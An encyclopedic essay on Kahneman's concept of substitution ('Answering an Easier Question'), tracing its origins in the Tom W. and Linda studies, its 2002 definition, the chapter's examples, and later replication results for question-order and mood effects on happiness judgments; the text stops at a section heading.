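# "Answering an Easier Question": Substitution in Kahneman's Thinking, Fast and Slow

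## The idea before the book, 1973 to 2003

In the psychology of judgment, substitution means answering one question in place of another, usually without noticing. Asked how common something is, a person may judge how easily examples come to mind and give that as an estimate of frequency. The best-known account of the idea is "Answering an Easier Question", the ninth chapter of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The idea was by then nearly forty years old. It grew out of experiments that Kahneman ran with his closest collaborator, fellow psychologist Amos Tversky (1937–1996). It got a technical definition only after Tversky's death, in *Representativeness Revisited*, a 2002 book chapter by Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who was then at MIT's Sloan School of Management. That December, Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics for work he had done with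 Tversky, and he used his prize lecture to restate their early findings in the new terms.

Kahneman and Tversky began their collaboration by studying experts' statistical intuitions. In 1969 they surveyed 84 people at two psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks, about sample sizes and the chance that a result would replicate. The respondents made quick guesses and trusted small samples far too much, even though, as Kahneman and Frederick point out, most of the mathematical psychologists among them could have worked out the correct answers on the back of an envelope.

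### Two systems, and what comes to mind

Kahneman described the difference between the guess and the calculation with two labels that the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had proposed in 2000. System 1 covers mental operations that are fast, automatic and effortless. System 2 covers slow, effortful, deliberate ones, such as multiplying 17 by 258 or filling in a tax form. The labels refer to kinds of processes, not parts of the brain. In practice, the two can be told apart by effort. Because effortful tasks disrupt each other, Kahneman (2003), in the article version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, assigns a mental operation to System 2 if a second demanding task disrupts it.

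System 2 also checks what System 1 proposes, but only lightly. Frederick's standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Half of a group of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, as did 56% of 293 students at the University of Michigan, though any of them could have caught the error by adding the two prices. Kahneman knew that talk of one system "monitoring" another sounds like a story about two little people in the head. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, another 2003 article based on the lecture, he calls the phrase shorthand for a hypothesis about what would happen if something disrupted effortful thought. For the puzzle, the prediction is that more people will say ten cents while trying to remember a list of words.

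Which answer comes to mind depends on accessibility, Kahneman's term for how easily a thought or impression arises. He introduces it with a stack of toy blocks. People get an immediate impression of the tower's height, but they have to multiply to find the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. When the same blocks are spread over a table, the area is immediately apparent and the height of the tower they could form is not. A glance at a set of lines gives their average length, while their total length takes work. People register some properties constantly and without trying, including size, distance, similarity, and whether a thing is good or bad, but probability is not one of them. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the prize lecture, Kahneman (2002) admits that no general theory of accessibility exists, but holds that the concept is still testable because judgments of less accessible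 properties should be slower and suffer more from a competing task.

### From three heuristics to one definition

The early research had no such framework. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. In representativeness, people judge how probable an outcome is by how much it resembles the evidence. In availability, they judge how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind. In anchoring, their estimates stay too close to a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman compared these heuristics to judging distance by blur, which usually helps but makes a mountain look too far away on a foggy day.

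The 1974 article never defined "heuristic" and used the word variously for a principle, a process and a cue. Kahneman later judged that this vagueness did no harm, because the program dealt with only three heuristics and defined each one separately. But the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained in 1991 that representativeness and availability were "largely undefined concepts" that could explain almost anything after the fact.

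An October 1972 draft of the first Tom W. study, Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction*, already describes people as reducing judgments of likelihood to judgments of similarity. Thirty years later, Kahneman and Frederick turned that remark about one heuristic into a general account, which they called attribute substitution. When the attribute of an object that a person means to assess (the *target attribute*) is hard to reach, the person instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the *heuristic attribute*), and gives the answer on the scale of the original question. In one of Kahneman's examples, a person who has to estimate the share of long-distance couples who split up within a year may instead go by how easily they can think of couples who parted quickly.

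This revision widened the idea. The definition doesn't mention probability, so Kahneman could apply it to misjudging the size of a figure in a photograph, rating one's happiness just after a question about dating, and judging a technology by how much one likes it. The revision also gave System 2 a part in every error. The 1974 article had implied that relying on blur to judge distance must lead to errors. But people know when the day is hazy and could allow for it, though they mostly don't. In the revised account, System 1 produces the false impression, and System 2 separately fails by letting it stand as a considered judgment.

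The definition also excluded anchoring, one of the original three heuristics. An anchor makes a particular *value* of the target attribute more accessible, but it does not substitute another attribute. A person who has just considered a high number for the African countries in the United Nations may guess too high, but they are still estimating the number of countries.

Kahneman conceded that the account still does not predict which heuristic attribute a person will use on a given occasion, and that there is no finite list of candidates. Some of Gigerenzer's complaint therefore still holds unless an experimenter can measure the supposed substitute independently, which Kahneman and Tversky had a method for doing.

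### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that resemblance needs no prior definition if respondents can rank it. One group ranks a set of outcomes by how well each resembles a description, and a second group ranks the same outcomes by how probable each is. If people judge probability by resemblance, the two rankings should coincide.

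Matching rankings of resemblance and probability prove little by themselves, since things that look alike often do belong together. A strict test needs a case where the two should differ, and Kahneman and Tversky (1973) built one in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They wrote a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent but uncreative, liked order and tidy systems, made corny puns, and had little sympathy for other people. Three groups then worked on the same nine fields of graduate study. The first never saw the sketch and estimated what percentage of American graduate students were in each field (the base rates). The second ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to their typical student. The third, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked them by how likely Tom was to be studying there now. The third group was also told that a psychologist had written the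 sketch when Tom was in high school, based on projective tests, a kind of personality test.

| Field | Base rate (mean estimate) | Resemblance (mean rank) | Likelihood (mean rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
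| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The psychology students' median estimate was that predictions based on projective tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. By the first group's figures, guessing humanities and education for everybody would be right about 20% of the time. By their own estimate, then, the sketch was nearly worthless, and a forecaster with evidence that weak should rely on the base rates.

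Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, so base rates and resemblance were negatively correlated (−.65, according to the Nobel lecture). Anyone who ranked the fields mainly by base rates would therefore have produced likelihood rankings that correlated negatively with resemblance, but the actual correlation was .97.

(The −.65 has wandered a little. The 1973 paper reports it for likelihood against base rates, and the 2003 articles print −.62 for resemblance against base rates, −.63 for likelihood against base rates, and .98 where the original had .97. Recalculating from the averages in the table gives −.61, −.63 and .98, so the later figures look right. The argument is the same with either set.)

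More than 95% of the psychology students ranked computer science as more likely than humanities and education, though the estimated base rates favored humanities and education by about three to one. Bayes' rule multiplies those prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so the ranking is defensible only if such a sketch is at least three times as likely to describe a computer scientist as a humanities student. An accurate sketch might be that informative, but these respondents had just said they put very little trust in sketches of this kind.

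Gigerenzer objected that nobody had told the respondents Tom was drawn at random from the student population, so the base rates might not apply to him. Kahneman and Tversky replied by pointing to a second study in the same 1973 paper, in which they gave respondents five sketches and said the cases had been selected at random. They also told one group that people like them got 55% of such predictions right, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident, giving a mean estimate of .56 that their first choice was correct, against .70 in the first group, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. Across the five sketches, judged likelihood had correlations of .88 to .96 with resemblance and −.35 to .62 with base rates. For a sixth case, Don, respondents learned only that he was a graduate student who had taken part in the study. There the correlation with base rates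 was .74, which showed that people knew the base rates and used them when they had no description to go on.

Two further studies gave even higher correlations. The first described Linda, another invented character, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student cared about discrimination and social justice. One group ranked eight possible outcomes for her by resemblance and another ranked them by probability, and the mean rankings correlated at .99. In the resemblance group, 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which is reasonable. In the probability group, 89% did the same, which is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the other study, by Tversky and Derek Koehler, participants judged the home team's chances in 20 basketball games and later rated the strength of the teams, again with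 a correlation of .99. This result is weaker evidence for substitution than the high correlation might imply, because a sensible forecaster would consult the relative strength of the two teams anyway.

### Did respondents misread the question?

Kahneman himself raised the possibility that respondents substitute nothing and simply take "how probable is it?" to mean something like "how well does it fit?" He granted that this could be true of the basketball games. He thought it highly unlikely for Tom W. and Linda, because educated people do not have a concept of probability that coincides exactly with similarity. He proposed instead that the impression of similarity comes first and is close enough to probability that a lax System 2 accepts it. On this view, respondents understand the question but fail to notice that they have answered a different one, and when they do notice, they revise or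 abandon their answer.

As stated, that is an appeal to plausibility. The ranking test cannot settle the matter alone because, as Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1996, it depends on what respondents take "probability" and "similarity" to mean. They regarded this as normal for research on perception, since studies of loudness also depend on what listeners mean by "loud". The comparison is fair, but on the rival reading, respondents understand "probable" loosely.

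Other results are stronger evidence against it, and the best is the result for Don. Respondents followed resemblance for five described students but base rates for Don, the sixth, in answer to the same question about likelihood, so they evidently did not take "likely" to mean "similar". Bets are also evidence, because a bet pays out on what is true, however well the description fits, and most people whom Kahneman and Tversky asked still preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather than that she was a bank teller. In 1996 they went further and avoided the word "probability". They asked Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description and to estimate how many were in various occupations. Students who estimated only high school teachers and bank tellers gave a median in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers. A second group, given "bank tellers and active feminists"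 instead of "bank tellers", gave a median of more than 50 for that item. Neither group saw the other's item, so nobody had reason to read "bank tellers" as "bank tellers who are *not* feminists". When a third group judged both items, 64% gave logically consistent answers, which fits Kahneman's claim that people correct themselves once they notice the mistake.

### From group averages to one person's mind

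The correlation of .97 is weaker evidence of how individuals think than it may seem, because it is calculated from nine points, each an average over dozens of people, and no one contributed to both rankings. If each respondent ranked by resemblance plus a good deal of random noise, averaging over 114 of them would shrink the noise more than tenfold, and the means would line up almost perfectly even though no individual's ranking did. A minority who went by base rates would also have little effect on the averages.

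Kahneman's partial answer was that respondents had ranked nine fields, so wide disagreement would have pulled every field's average toward 5, the middle rank. The likelihood averages ran from 2.5 to 8.0. Respondents therefore largely agreed, and their order almost exactly matched the order of resemblance.

The 1973 paper also has some evidence about individuals, such as the 95% of respondents who put computer science above humanities and education. In the study with five sketches, Kahneman and Tversky correlated each respondent's own average rankings with the base rates, and these correlations averaged .13 in one group and .16 in the other. The 1972 draft adds a follow-up to the Tom W. task. Straight after the task, Kahneman and Tversky told the psychology students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children and asked for an explanation. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch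 might have been inaccurate. These results show individuals neglecting base rates and clinging to a poor description, but they don't show that each person relied on resemblance instead.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted a version of this limit when they defended comparisons between groups. They wrote that even if every estimate for feminist bank tellers in one group exceeds every estimate for bank tellers in another, no particular person has committed an error. They compared this to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient took both. The analogy holds for the claim that people in general are disposed to judge inconsistently, but not for the claim that they do so *without noticing*, because a ranking doesn't show what the person thought they were doing. Kahneman inferred that people don't notice from the graduate students' failure to correct their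 rankings. The students were capable of reasoning that library science has very few students and marking it down, but few if any seem to have thought of it.

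## What the 2011 chapter says

"Answering an Easier Question" ends the book's first part, which introduces the two systems, and leads into the second, on heuristics and biases. In it, Kahneman extends substitution from students ranking fields of study to almost any quick opinion about a complicated matter.

Kahneman starts by observing that people are rarely stumped, though a question such as 17 × 24 brings no answer to mind. They distrust strangers they know little about, and feel sure that a business will succeed even though they haven't analyzed it. In the opening passage, which the competition-law site Network Law Review reprints, he adds that people often have answers to questions they "do not completely understand", and that they rely on evidence they can neither explain nor defend.

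Kahneman proposes that when a hard question gets no satisfactory answer quickly, System 1 answers an easier, related question instead. He calls the question a person intends to answer the *target question* and the easier one the *heuristic question*. System 2, which he describes as lazy, usually accepts the answer.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman also describes quick answers that come from skill rather than substitution. In one example, a fire commander ordered his men out of a burning house without knowing why, moments before the floor collapsed. The fire had been oddly quiet and his ears oddly hot, and long experience had taught him to respond to such signs. Someone with the relevant skill recognizes the situation and is probably right, while someone without it may get a heuristic answer. If neither kind of answer comes to mind, the person has to think slowly, as with 17 × 24. An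 answer to the wrong question can feel as certain as an expert's, so people can't use their confidence to tell which kind they have.

### Pólya's easier problem

Deliberately switching to an easier question can be a sound method. For contrast, Kahneman cites the mathematician George Pólya, who recommended it to students who were stuck in *How to Solve It* (1945). In his checklist, Pólya advises them to look for "a more accessible related problem" and later to check the result.

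In a foreword to Pólya's book, Ian Stewart, another mathematician, gives the example of connecting three kitchen appliances to three plugs without letting the cables cross. The layout makes this look difficult, but if the floor were putty, the solver could twist it until two of the appliances traded places, and the solution would be obvious. The solver would then have to twist the floor back, carrying the cables along, to solve the original puzzle. Stewart says mathematicians often forget to write down this last step because they are so pleased to have solved the problem.

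Pólya's student knows that there are two problems and that the answer to the easier one must be used to solve the original. In Kahneman's account, people never choose the easier question and usually don't know they have answered it, so they have no reason to ask whether their answer fits the original question.

(Kahneman quotes Pólya as saying that if you can't solve a problem, there is an easier one you *can* solve. The line may not be Pólya's. Readers of John D. Cook's mathematics blog searched *How to Solve It* and found a version only in John Conway's foreword to a 2004 printing, where the easier problem is one you *can't* solve. The checklist supports the contrast without it.)

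### The mental shotgun

Kahneman uses the "mental shotgun" to explain how people arrive at an answer to the heuristic question without choosing that question. He argues that people have imprecise control over their own thinking, so intending to work out one thing sets off other computations as well. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, a talk from July 2011, Kahneman describes two experiments that he also uses in the book's eighth chapter, "How Judgments Happen".

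In the first, people listened to pairs of words and judged whether they rhymed. "Vote" rhymes with both "note" and "goat", but people took much longer to say so for "goat". They never saw the words, and spelling doesn't affect whether two words rhyme. The delay suggests that they called up the spelling anyway and that the mismatch slowed them down.

In the second experiment, people judged whether sentences were literally true, after the experimenters explained that metaphors did not count. "Some roads are snakes" and "Some jobs are jails" are both literally false, but people were slow to reject them because they make sense as metaphors. "Some jobs are snakes" has no obvious metaphorical meaning, and people rejected it easily.

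Both results are good evidence that people compute things nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence for substitution, because the unwanted answer only delayed the right one. Listeners still agreed that "vote" and "goat" rhyme. To explain substitution, Kahneman proposes that an unintended computation sometimes finishes so much sooner than the intended one that it supplies the response. That is plausible for Linda, because resemblance is much more accessible than probability. But rhyme and literal truth are easy to judge, so neither experiment tests what happens when the target question is hard.

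### Intensity matching

The answer to a heuristic question is often not in the form the original question requires. For example, a person may feel sad about dolphins when the original question asks for a sum of money. Kahneman calls the conversion intensity matching, which means turning the strength of a feeling on one scale into an equally extreme value on another.

Kahneman's example is Julie, who read fluently when she was four. He asks how many stories a building would need to be as tall as Julie's reading was advanced. The question is absurd, but people can answer it, and they roughly agree that two stories is not enough and 25 may be too many. They use the same ability when they predict Julie's grade point average (GPA) at the end of college, picking a GPA about as impressive as reading at four.

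Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a description of a college freshman as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hardworking and inquisitive. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, they asked one group what percentage of descriptions of freshmen would impress them more, and another group what percentage of freshmen would earn a higher GPA. The two groups gave the same answers, which generally put the student in the top 15% but not the top 3%. The GPA predictions should have been more moderate, because five adjectives are weak evidence of a student's future grades.

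Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that Julie read earlier than 95% of children, that college GPAs have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, that both measures follow a normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is .3. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so matching gives:

3.1 + (1.645 × 0.4) ≈ 3.76

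In the book's eighteenth chapter, Kahneman recommends a correction. Start from the average GPA, find the GPA that matches the evidence, estimate the correlation, and move that fraction of the way from the average toward the match:

3.1 + 0.3 × (3.76 − 3.1) ≈ 3.30

The corrected prediction is at about the 69th percentile. On these assumptions, only about one in nine children who read as early as Julie would earn a GPA of 3.76 or more. The intuitive prediction is correctly above average, since early readers do somewhat better than average, but it is much too high. In a later account reported by Farnam Street, Kahneman put the typical guess at around 3.8 and called the reasoning "idiotic statistically".

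### Five pairs of questions

The chapter centers on a table of five target questions and the heuristic questions that might replace them. Kahneman then lists issues one would have to settle before giving a reasoned answer. The economics site Econlib reprints this passage.

| Target question | Heuristic question | What a reasoned answer would require |
|---|---|---|
| How much would I give to save an endangered species? | How strongly do I feel about dying dolphins? | Comparing other causes, environmental or not |
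| How happy am I with my life these days? | What mood am I in now? | Deciding what happiness means |
| How popular will the president be in six months? | How popular is the president now? | Forecasting political events |
| How should the law punish financial advisers who prey on the elderly? | How angry do such people make me? | Knowing the usual sentences for other financial crimes |
| How far will this primary candidate go in politics? | Does she look like a political winner? | Judging the strength of her competition |

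Kahneman thinks it "completely impractical" to deal with all of this seriously whenever such a question comes up. He says the heuristic alternative "sometimes works fairly well and sometimes leads to serious errors". How well it works varies a good deal across the five pairs.

The dolphin pair involves both mechanisms. Through the mental shotgun, a person who hears the question about endangered species thinks of a particular animal and has a feeling about it, whether or not they meant to consult that feeling. Intensity matching then turns the feeling into dollars. If dying dolphins upset the person more than most causes do, they name a sum that is large compared with what they usually give. They have not considered how many animals the money would save or what else it could pay for.

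Some evidence for this pair comes from a 1994 study by Kahneman and Ilana Ritov, which Kahneman describes in his Nobel lecture. They ranked 37 public causes by people's average answers to questions about how important the issue was, how much they would donate, how strongly they would support political action, and how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four rankings were very similar. Kahneman thinks people had one feeling about each cause and expressed it on four scales. The result fits that explanation, but careful donors would also give more to causes they considered important, so similar rankings alone don't show that anyone answered the wrong question.

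The question about financial advisers works the same way, with anger in place of sadness. In the lecture, Kahneman cites work with David Schkade and Cass Sunstein that treated jurors' awards of punitive damages as outrage translated into dollars. Outrage is at least relevant to punishment, but it leaves out how courts treat comparable offenses.

For the president, the easier question is a good guide because both questions concern the same quantity at two dates. A careful forecaster would also start from today's figure. The arithmetic from Julie's case shows why this substitution is safer. With a correlation of .3, matching overshoots by 70% of the distance from the average. Suppose instead that the correlation between a president's popularity now and in six months is .8 (another invented figure), and that popularity varies about equally at both dates. A president who is 10 points more popular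 than average should then expect to be about 8 points above average, so repeating today's figure would overshoot by about 2 points. Slow thinking might not do much better, because nobody can foresee most of the events that will change the number.

How much error a substitution introduces therefore depends on how closely the two answers correspond, which can't be judged from how easy the heuristic question is. Whether a candidate looks like a winner may help predict whether she will win, if voters respond to her looks too, but it gives no information about her opponents.

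### Equal figures and Ford shares

Kahneman also gives a visual example, a picture from *Mind Sights* by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which figures of equal size appear in a scene drawn with depth. The question is whether one figure is larger than another *as printed on the page*. The figure that seems farther away looks larger, so people tend to say that it is.

In the Nobel lecture, Kahneman had made the same point with a picture of two horses. Viewers are asked to judge the size of each image on the page, and the two images are identical. But most viewers have an impression only of the three-dimensional animal's size, and they report it in the units appropriate to the flat image. Painters and experienced photographers do better. As with Tom W., Kahneman doubts that people misread the question. Unlike the questions about happiness and the right donation, this one has a correct answer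 that anyone can check with a ruler.

The comparison with vision seems to fit some of Kahneman's cases better than others, though. In the book's first chapter, he discusses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the fins at their ends. People who have measured the lines know they are equal but still see one as longer. Kahneman regards errors of thought as similar, and since people can't switch off the impression, he advises them to recognize situations in which mistakes are likely. But a donor who stops to consider other causes may no longer feel that the first sum was correct.

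The introduction has an example with more at stake. The chief investment officer of a large financial firm told Kahneman that he had just put tens of millions of dollars into Ford Motor Company shares. He had been impressed at an automobile show: "Boy, do they know how to make a car!" An economist would have asked whether the shares were underpriced, but as far as Kahneman could tell, the officer had not. To decide whether to invest in Ford, he had instead asked himself whether he liked its cars. Kahneman admits that the heuristics he and Tversky originally studied do little to explain this decision. The wider definition from 2002 does explain it, because it also allows a feeling of liking to serve as a substitute.

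The story is weaker evidence than the picture, because a single conversation can't show whether the officer answered an easier question or reasoned badly about the target question. He knew that the cars had persuaded him, and said so. He may have believed that a company with good cars would have rising shares, overlooking the possibility that the price already reflects the quality of the cars. That would be a bad argument, but it would still be about the target question.

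### From attributes to questions

The chapter mostly restates the 2002 theory in plainer words. Kahneman writes of two questions instead of the target attribute and heuristic attribute that he and Frederick described. He also invites readers to treat the book as "a psychodrama with two characters", with the two systems as the characters.

Both changes serve the book's stated aim. Kahneman writes that he wants to give people a better vocabulary for discussing each other's judgments at the office watercooler. He compares this to medicine, where the name of a disease brings together its symptoms, causes and treatments. He expects gossip to help because people see others' mistakes more easily than their own, and because anyone who anticipates intelligent criticism has a reason to examine their own choices first. The chapters therefore end with sentences that a colleague might say, such as "This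 is your System 1 talking." Pairs of questions suit this purpose well because people can ask which question a colleague has answered without using terms like "heuristic attribute" and "target attribute."

In the July talk, Kahneman said that he was losing friends among psychologists over the characters "System 1" and "System 2". He added that the people who proposed those labels had since moved to "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes. He called the characters fictitious but defended them as an aid to memory. People remember routes better than lists, so memory champions place the items of a list along a route. People are also good at remembering what a particular agent tends to do, so he attached the properties of fast thinking to an agent.

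In the book, as in 2003, Kahneman treats sentences about what a system does as shorthand. "System 2 calculates products" stands for a set of facts about mental arithmetic, such as that it is voluntary and dilates the pupils. Translating "System 1 answers an easier question" in the same way would require some independent sign that the person had evaluated the substitute.

The older vocabulary of attributes made it easier to see what that sign could be. An attribute belongs to an object and has a scale, so researchers can measure the supposed substitute separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did with Tom W. A question like "Does she look like a political winner?" is easier to understand than an attribute but harder to measure. It could refer to her confidence, her attractiveness, or her resemblance to past winners, and ranking the same candidates by each could give different results.

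The new wording also makes it less clear how substitution happens. In the Nobel lecture, Kahneman wrote that a person may answer "as if she had been asked" a different question, which doesn't imply that she ever considers a second one. In the chapter, he writes that System 1 "will find" an easier question when no satisfactory answer turns up quickly, which sounds like a search that begins after a first attempt has failed. But he also writes that heuristics are a consequence of the mental shotgun. In that case the easier answer is already there, so there is nothing to search for.

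These two descriptions lead to different predictions. If people search for an easier question only after failing to answer the hard one, substitution should occur only with hard questions, and the substitute should take a moment to appear. If the easier answer is a by-product, it can come first and displace an answer that the person could have worked out. Kahneman's own examples support the by-product description. In the July talk, he said of Linda that similarity comes in first and preempts the correct calculation. The comparison that people get wrong in her case is also fairly easy, since a single logical rule settles it.

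## How the chapter's evidence has fared

The main experiment in "Answering an Easier Question" is a student survey about happiness and dating, which Kahneman presents as one of the best examples of substitution. When students rated their happiness before saying how often they went on dates, the two answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the answers were closely related. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question left students with a feeling about their love lives, which they then reported as their happiness because the happiness question takes real thought to answer.

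### Happiness and dating

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, describe the experiment in a working paper. They published it the following year as *Priming and communication*. Kahneman calls the students German, but they were 180 first- and second-year students at the University of Illinois. (The working paper also has a small study of 40 students in Mannheim, which may be where the confusion began, but it had no question about dating.)

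The students filled in a 15-item questionnaire. One item asked how happy they were with life in general, on an 11-point scale, and another asked how many times a month they normally went out on a date. Sixty students answered the happiness question first and 60 answered the dating question first. The remaining 60 also answered the dating question first, but after reading an introduction that presented the two questions as a pair, about "two areas of life that may be important for people's overall well-being". Strack and colleagues ran the same design with another 180 students, but asked them how happy they were with their dating instead of how often they dated.

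| Condition | Happiness and dating frequency | Happiness and satisfaction with dating |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness question first | −.12 | .16 |
| Dating question first | .66 | .55 |
| Dating question first, presented as a pair | .15 | .26 |

Secondary accounts differ on the near-zero correlation, but Schwarz and Strack (1988), in *Evaluating one's life*, also give −.12, which is not significantly different from zero. The dating-frequency version matters because students answered with a number of dates, so they couldn't have produced the .66 correlation by ticking the same point on two identical scales.

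Average happiness was about the same in all three groups, but thinking about dating changed which students said they were happy.

Kahneman's chapter leaves out the third condition, which complicates his explanation. Those students had also just thought about their dating, yet the correlation fell to .15, not significantly above the level for students who answered the happiness question first. Strack and colleagues explain this by the rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. People try to tell a questioner something new. A man who has just said how his wife is will probably talk about his children if he is then asked, "And how is your family?" Similarly, students who saw the two questions as a pair seem to have taken "life in general" to mean the rest of their lives.

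So a feeling that comes easily to mind does not automatically become the answer. Students could set it aside, apparently without much effort, when the wording gave them a reason to. This is compatible with substitution if the students in the second condition had no reason to question what came to mind. It also fits the account Schwarz and Strack prefer, in which people can't review their whole lives in the minute or less they have for a survey question, so they stop searching once they have enough information to form a judgment. The students would then have answered the question about happiness, but based their answer on a small and lopsided sample of their lives. Both accounts predict a high correlation when the dating question comes first, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

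### Later tests of question order

Surveys had produced conflicting results before 1988. Strack and colleagues cite one in which 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy" when the general question came first, but only 38.1% did after a question about their marriage, although most were very happy with the marriage. In another survey, people reported more happiness after the marriage question than after a question about their finances. Strack and colleagues used the third condition to try to explain why the effect could go either way.

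Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi meta-analyzed the available studies in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgments* (2005), published six years before Kahneman's book. They found that item-order effects were generally weak, and their own first study, with 225 participants, failed to replicate the strong effect. On his blog, Replication Index, Schimmack adds that the pattern was inconsistent across studies and that strong effects came from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack.

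In 2018, Klein et al. ran a much larger test as part of Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published findings. They re-ran a 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai. The 1991 study had the same design as the dating experiment, but its questions were about satisfaction with one's relationship and with life as a whole.

| Study | Participants | Correlation, relationship question first | Correlation, life question first |
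|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1991) | 100 | .67 | .32 |
| Replication, all sites | 7,460 | .38 | .44 |
| Replication, sites where this task came first | 470 | .41 | .41 |

The difference across all sites was tiny and in the wrong direction. The last row is the fairest comparison, because participants in the original study had answered no other questions beforehand, and any earlier task might bring other parts of life to mind. The order made no difference in that row. A sample of 470 could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the original size.

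Strack and colleagues' theory allows a possible defense. They put the dating question at the bottom of one page and the happiness question at the top of the next so that students would not connect them. They also warned that placing questions back to back in the same format could make them look like a pair and weaken the effect. If only some participants in Many Labs 2 connected the two satisfaction questions, the opposing effects on the two groups' answers could have canceled out. But the 1991 study also used two satisfaction questions and found a large difference, so the defense would have to explain why participants connected them only in the later study.

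Nobody seems to have repeated the dating-frequency version on that scale. Its result is hard to dismiss as luck, since with 60 students in each group, a difference as large as that between correlations of −.12 and .66 would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments. But Kahneman presented it as an example of something common, and wrote that questions about students' finances or their relations with their parents would have the same effect. The later evidence counts heavily against that broader claim. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, which uses data from people who rated their lives more than once in the same interview, also found that the questions in between had only small effects on the final rating.

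### Happiness and mood

In one of the chapter's five pairs of questions, "What mood am I in now?" replaces "How happy am I with my life these days?" Schwarz and Gerald Clore had tested that idea in two experiments, reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They look back on both in a later article.

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates spent time in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Experimenters told some that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, and others that it had made them elated. A control group was told neither. Each student then described a happy or sad event in detail, to induce a matching mood, and rated their satisfaction with life. Sad memories lowered the ratings, but much less if students could blame the room for how they felt.

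In the second study, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked about their lives. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that people were more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather, even just by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?"

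Schwarz and Clore's account of mood is closer to Kahneman's idea than the dating experiment is. They hold that people implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and mistake their present mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging. Once people notice where the mood came from, they stop using it, which gives "without noticing" a testable meaning.

The samples were small, though. The telephone study had two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the conversation, which leaves about 14 people per group. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, and few influences on life satisfaction are nearly that large. In 2003, Schwarz and Clore were surprised by how "painless" the experiments had been, and could remember no extensive pretests or failed first attempts.

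In *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments of this kind, some closely copying earlier studies and others testing the same idea in a different way. Each experiment had between 118 and 401 participants, and there were about 2,000 in all. Most found no significant effect of mood on happiness or life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in the earlier research. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between weather and life satisfaction in survey data from more than a million Americans.

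Schwarz and Clore's 2003 defense predates these results, but parts of it apply. They argue that people use a mood only while its relevance goes unquestioned, so an experiment in which participants guess why they feel sad should find no effect. The weather study also depended on its timing. Its sunny days were the first two of spring after a long gray spell, when students came out to play Frisbee, and an ordinary sunny day in a national survey may not affect anyone's mood much. These are fair reasons to discount any one failure, but they are less convincing against nine experiments, several of them modeled on the originals.

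In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, the original authors Schwarz and Strack (1999) make the broader argument that people judge their happiness on the spot rather than looking up a stored level. In their 1988 chapter, they pointed out that when interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour, the answers never correlated above .60. Schimmack replies that ratings a month apart agree well, which would be odd if passing moods determined them. More recently, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, in which people repeatedly reported their feelings and satisfaction, found that global judgments of satisfaction follow current emotion to a considerable degree. But the design is correlational, and a person whose life is going well has good reason to be both cheerful and satisfied.

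One finding that Schwarz and Strack cite in support of their view fits poorly with Kahneman's account. When researchers asked Canadian adults to explain their ratings of their well-being, between 41% and 53% of the reasons they gave referred to how they felt at the moment. If people answer from their mood, many of them apparently know it and think it relevant.

### What the failures affect

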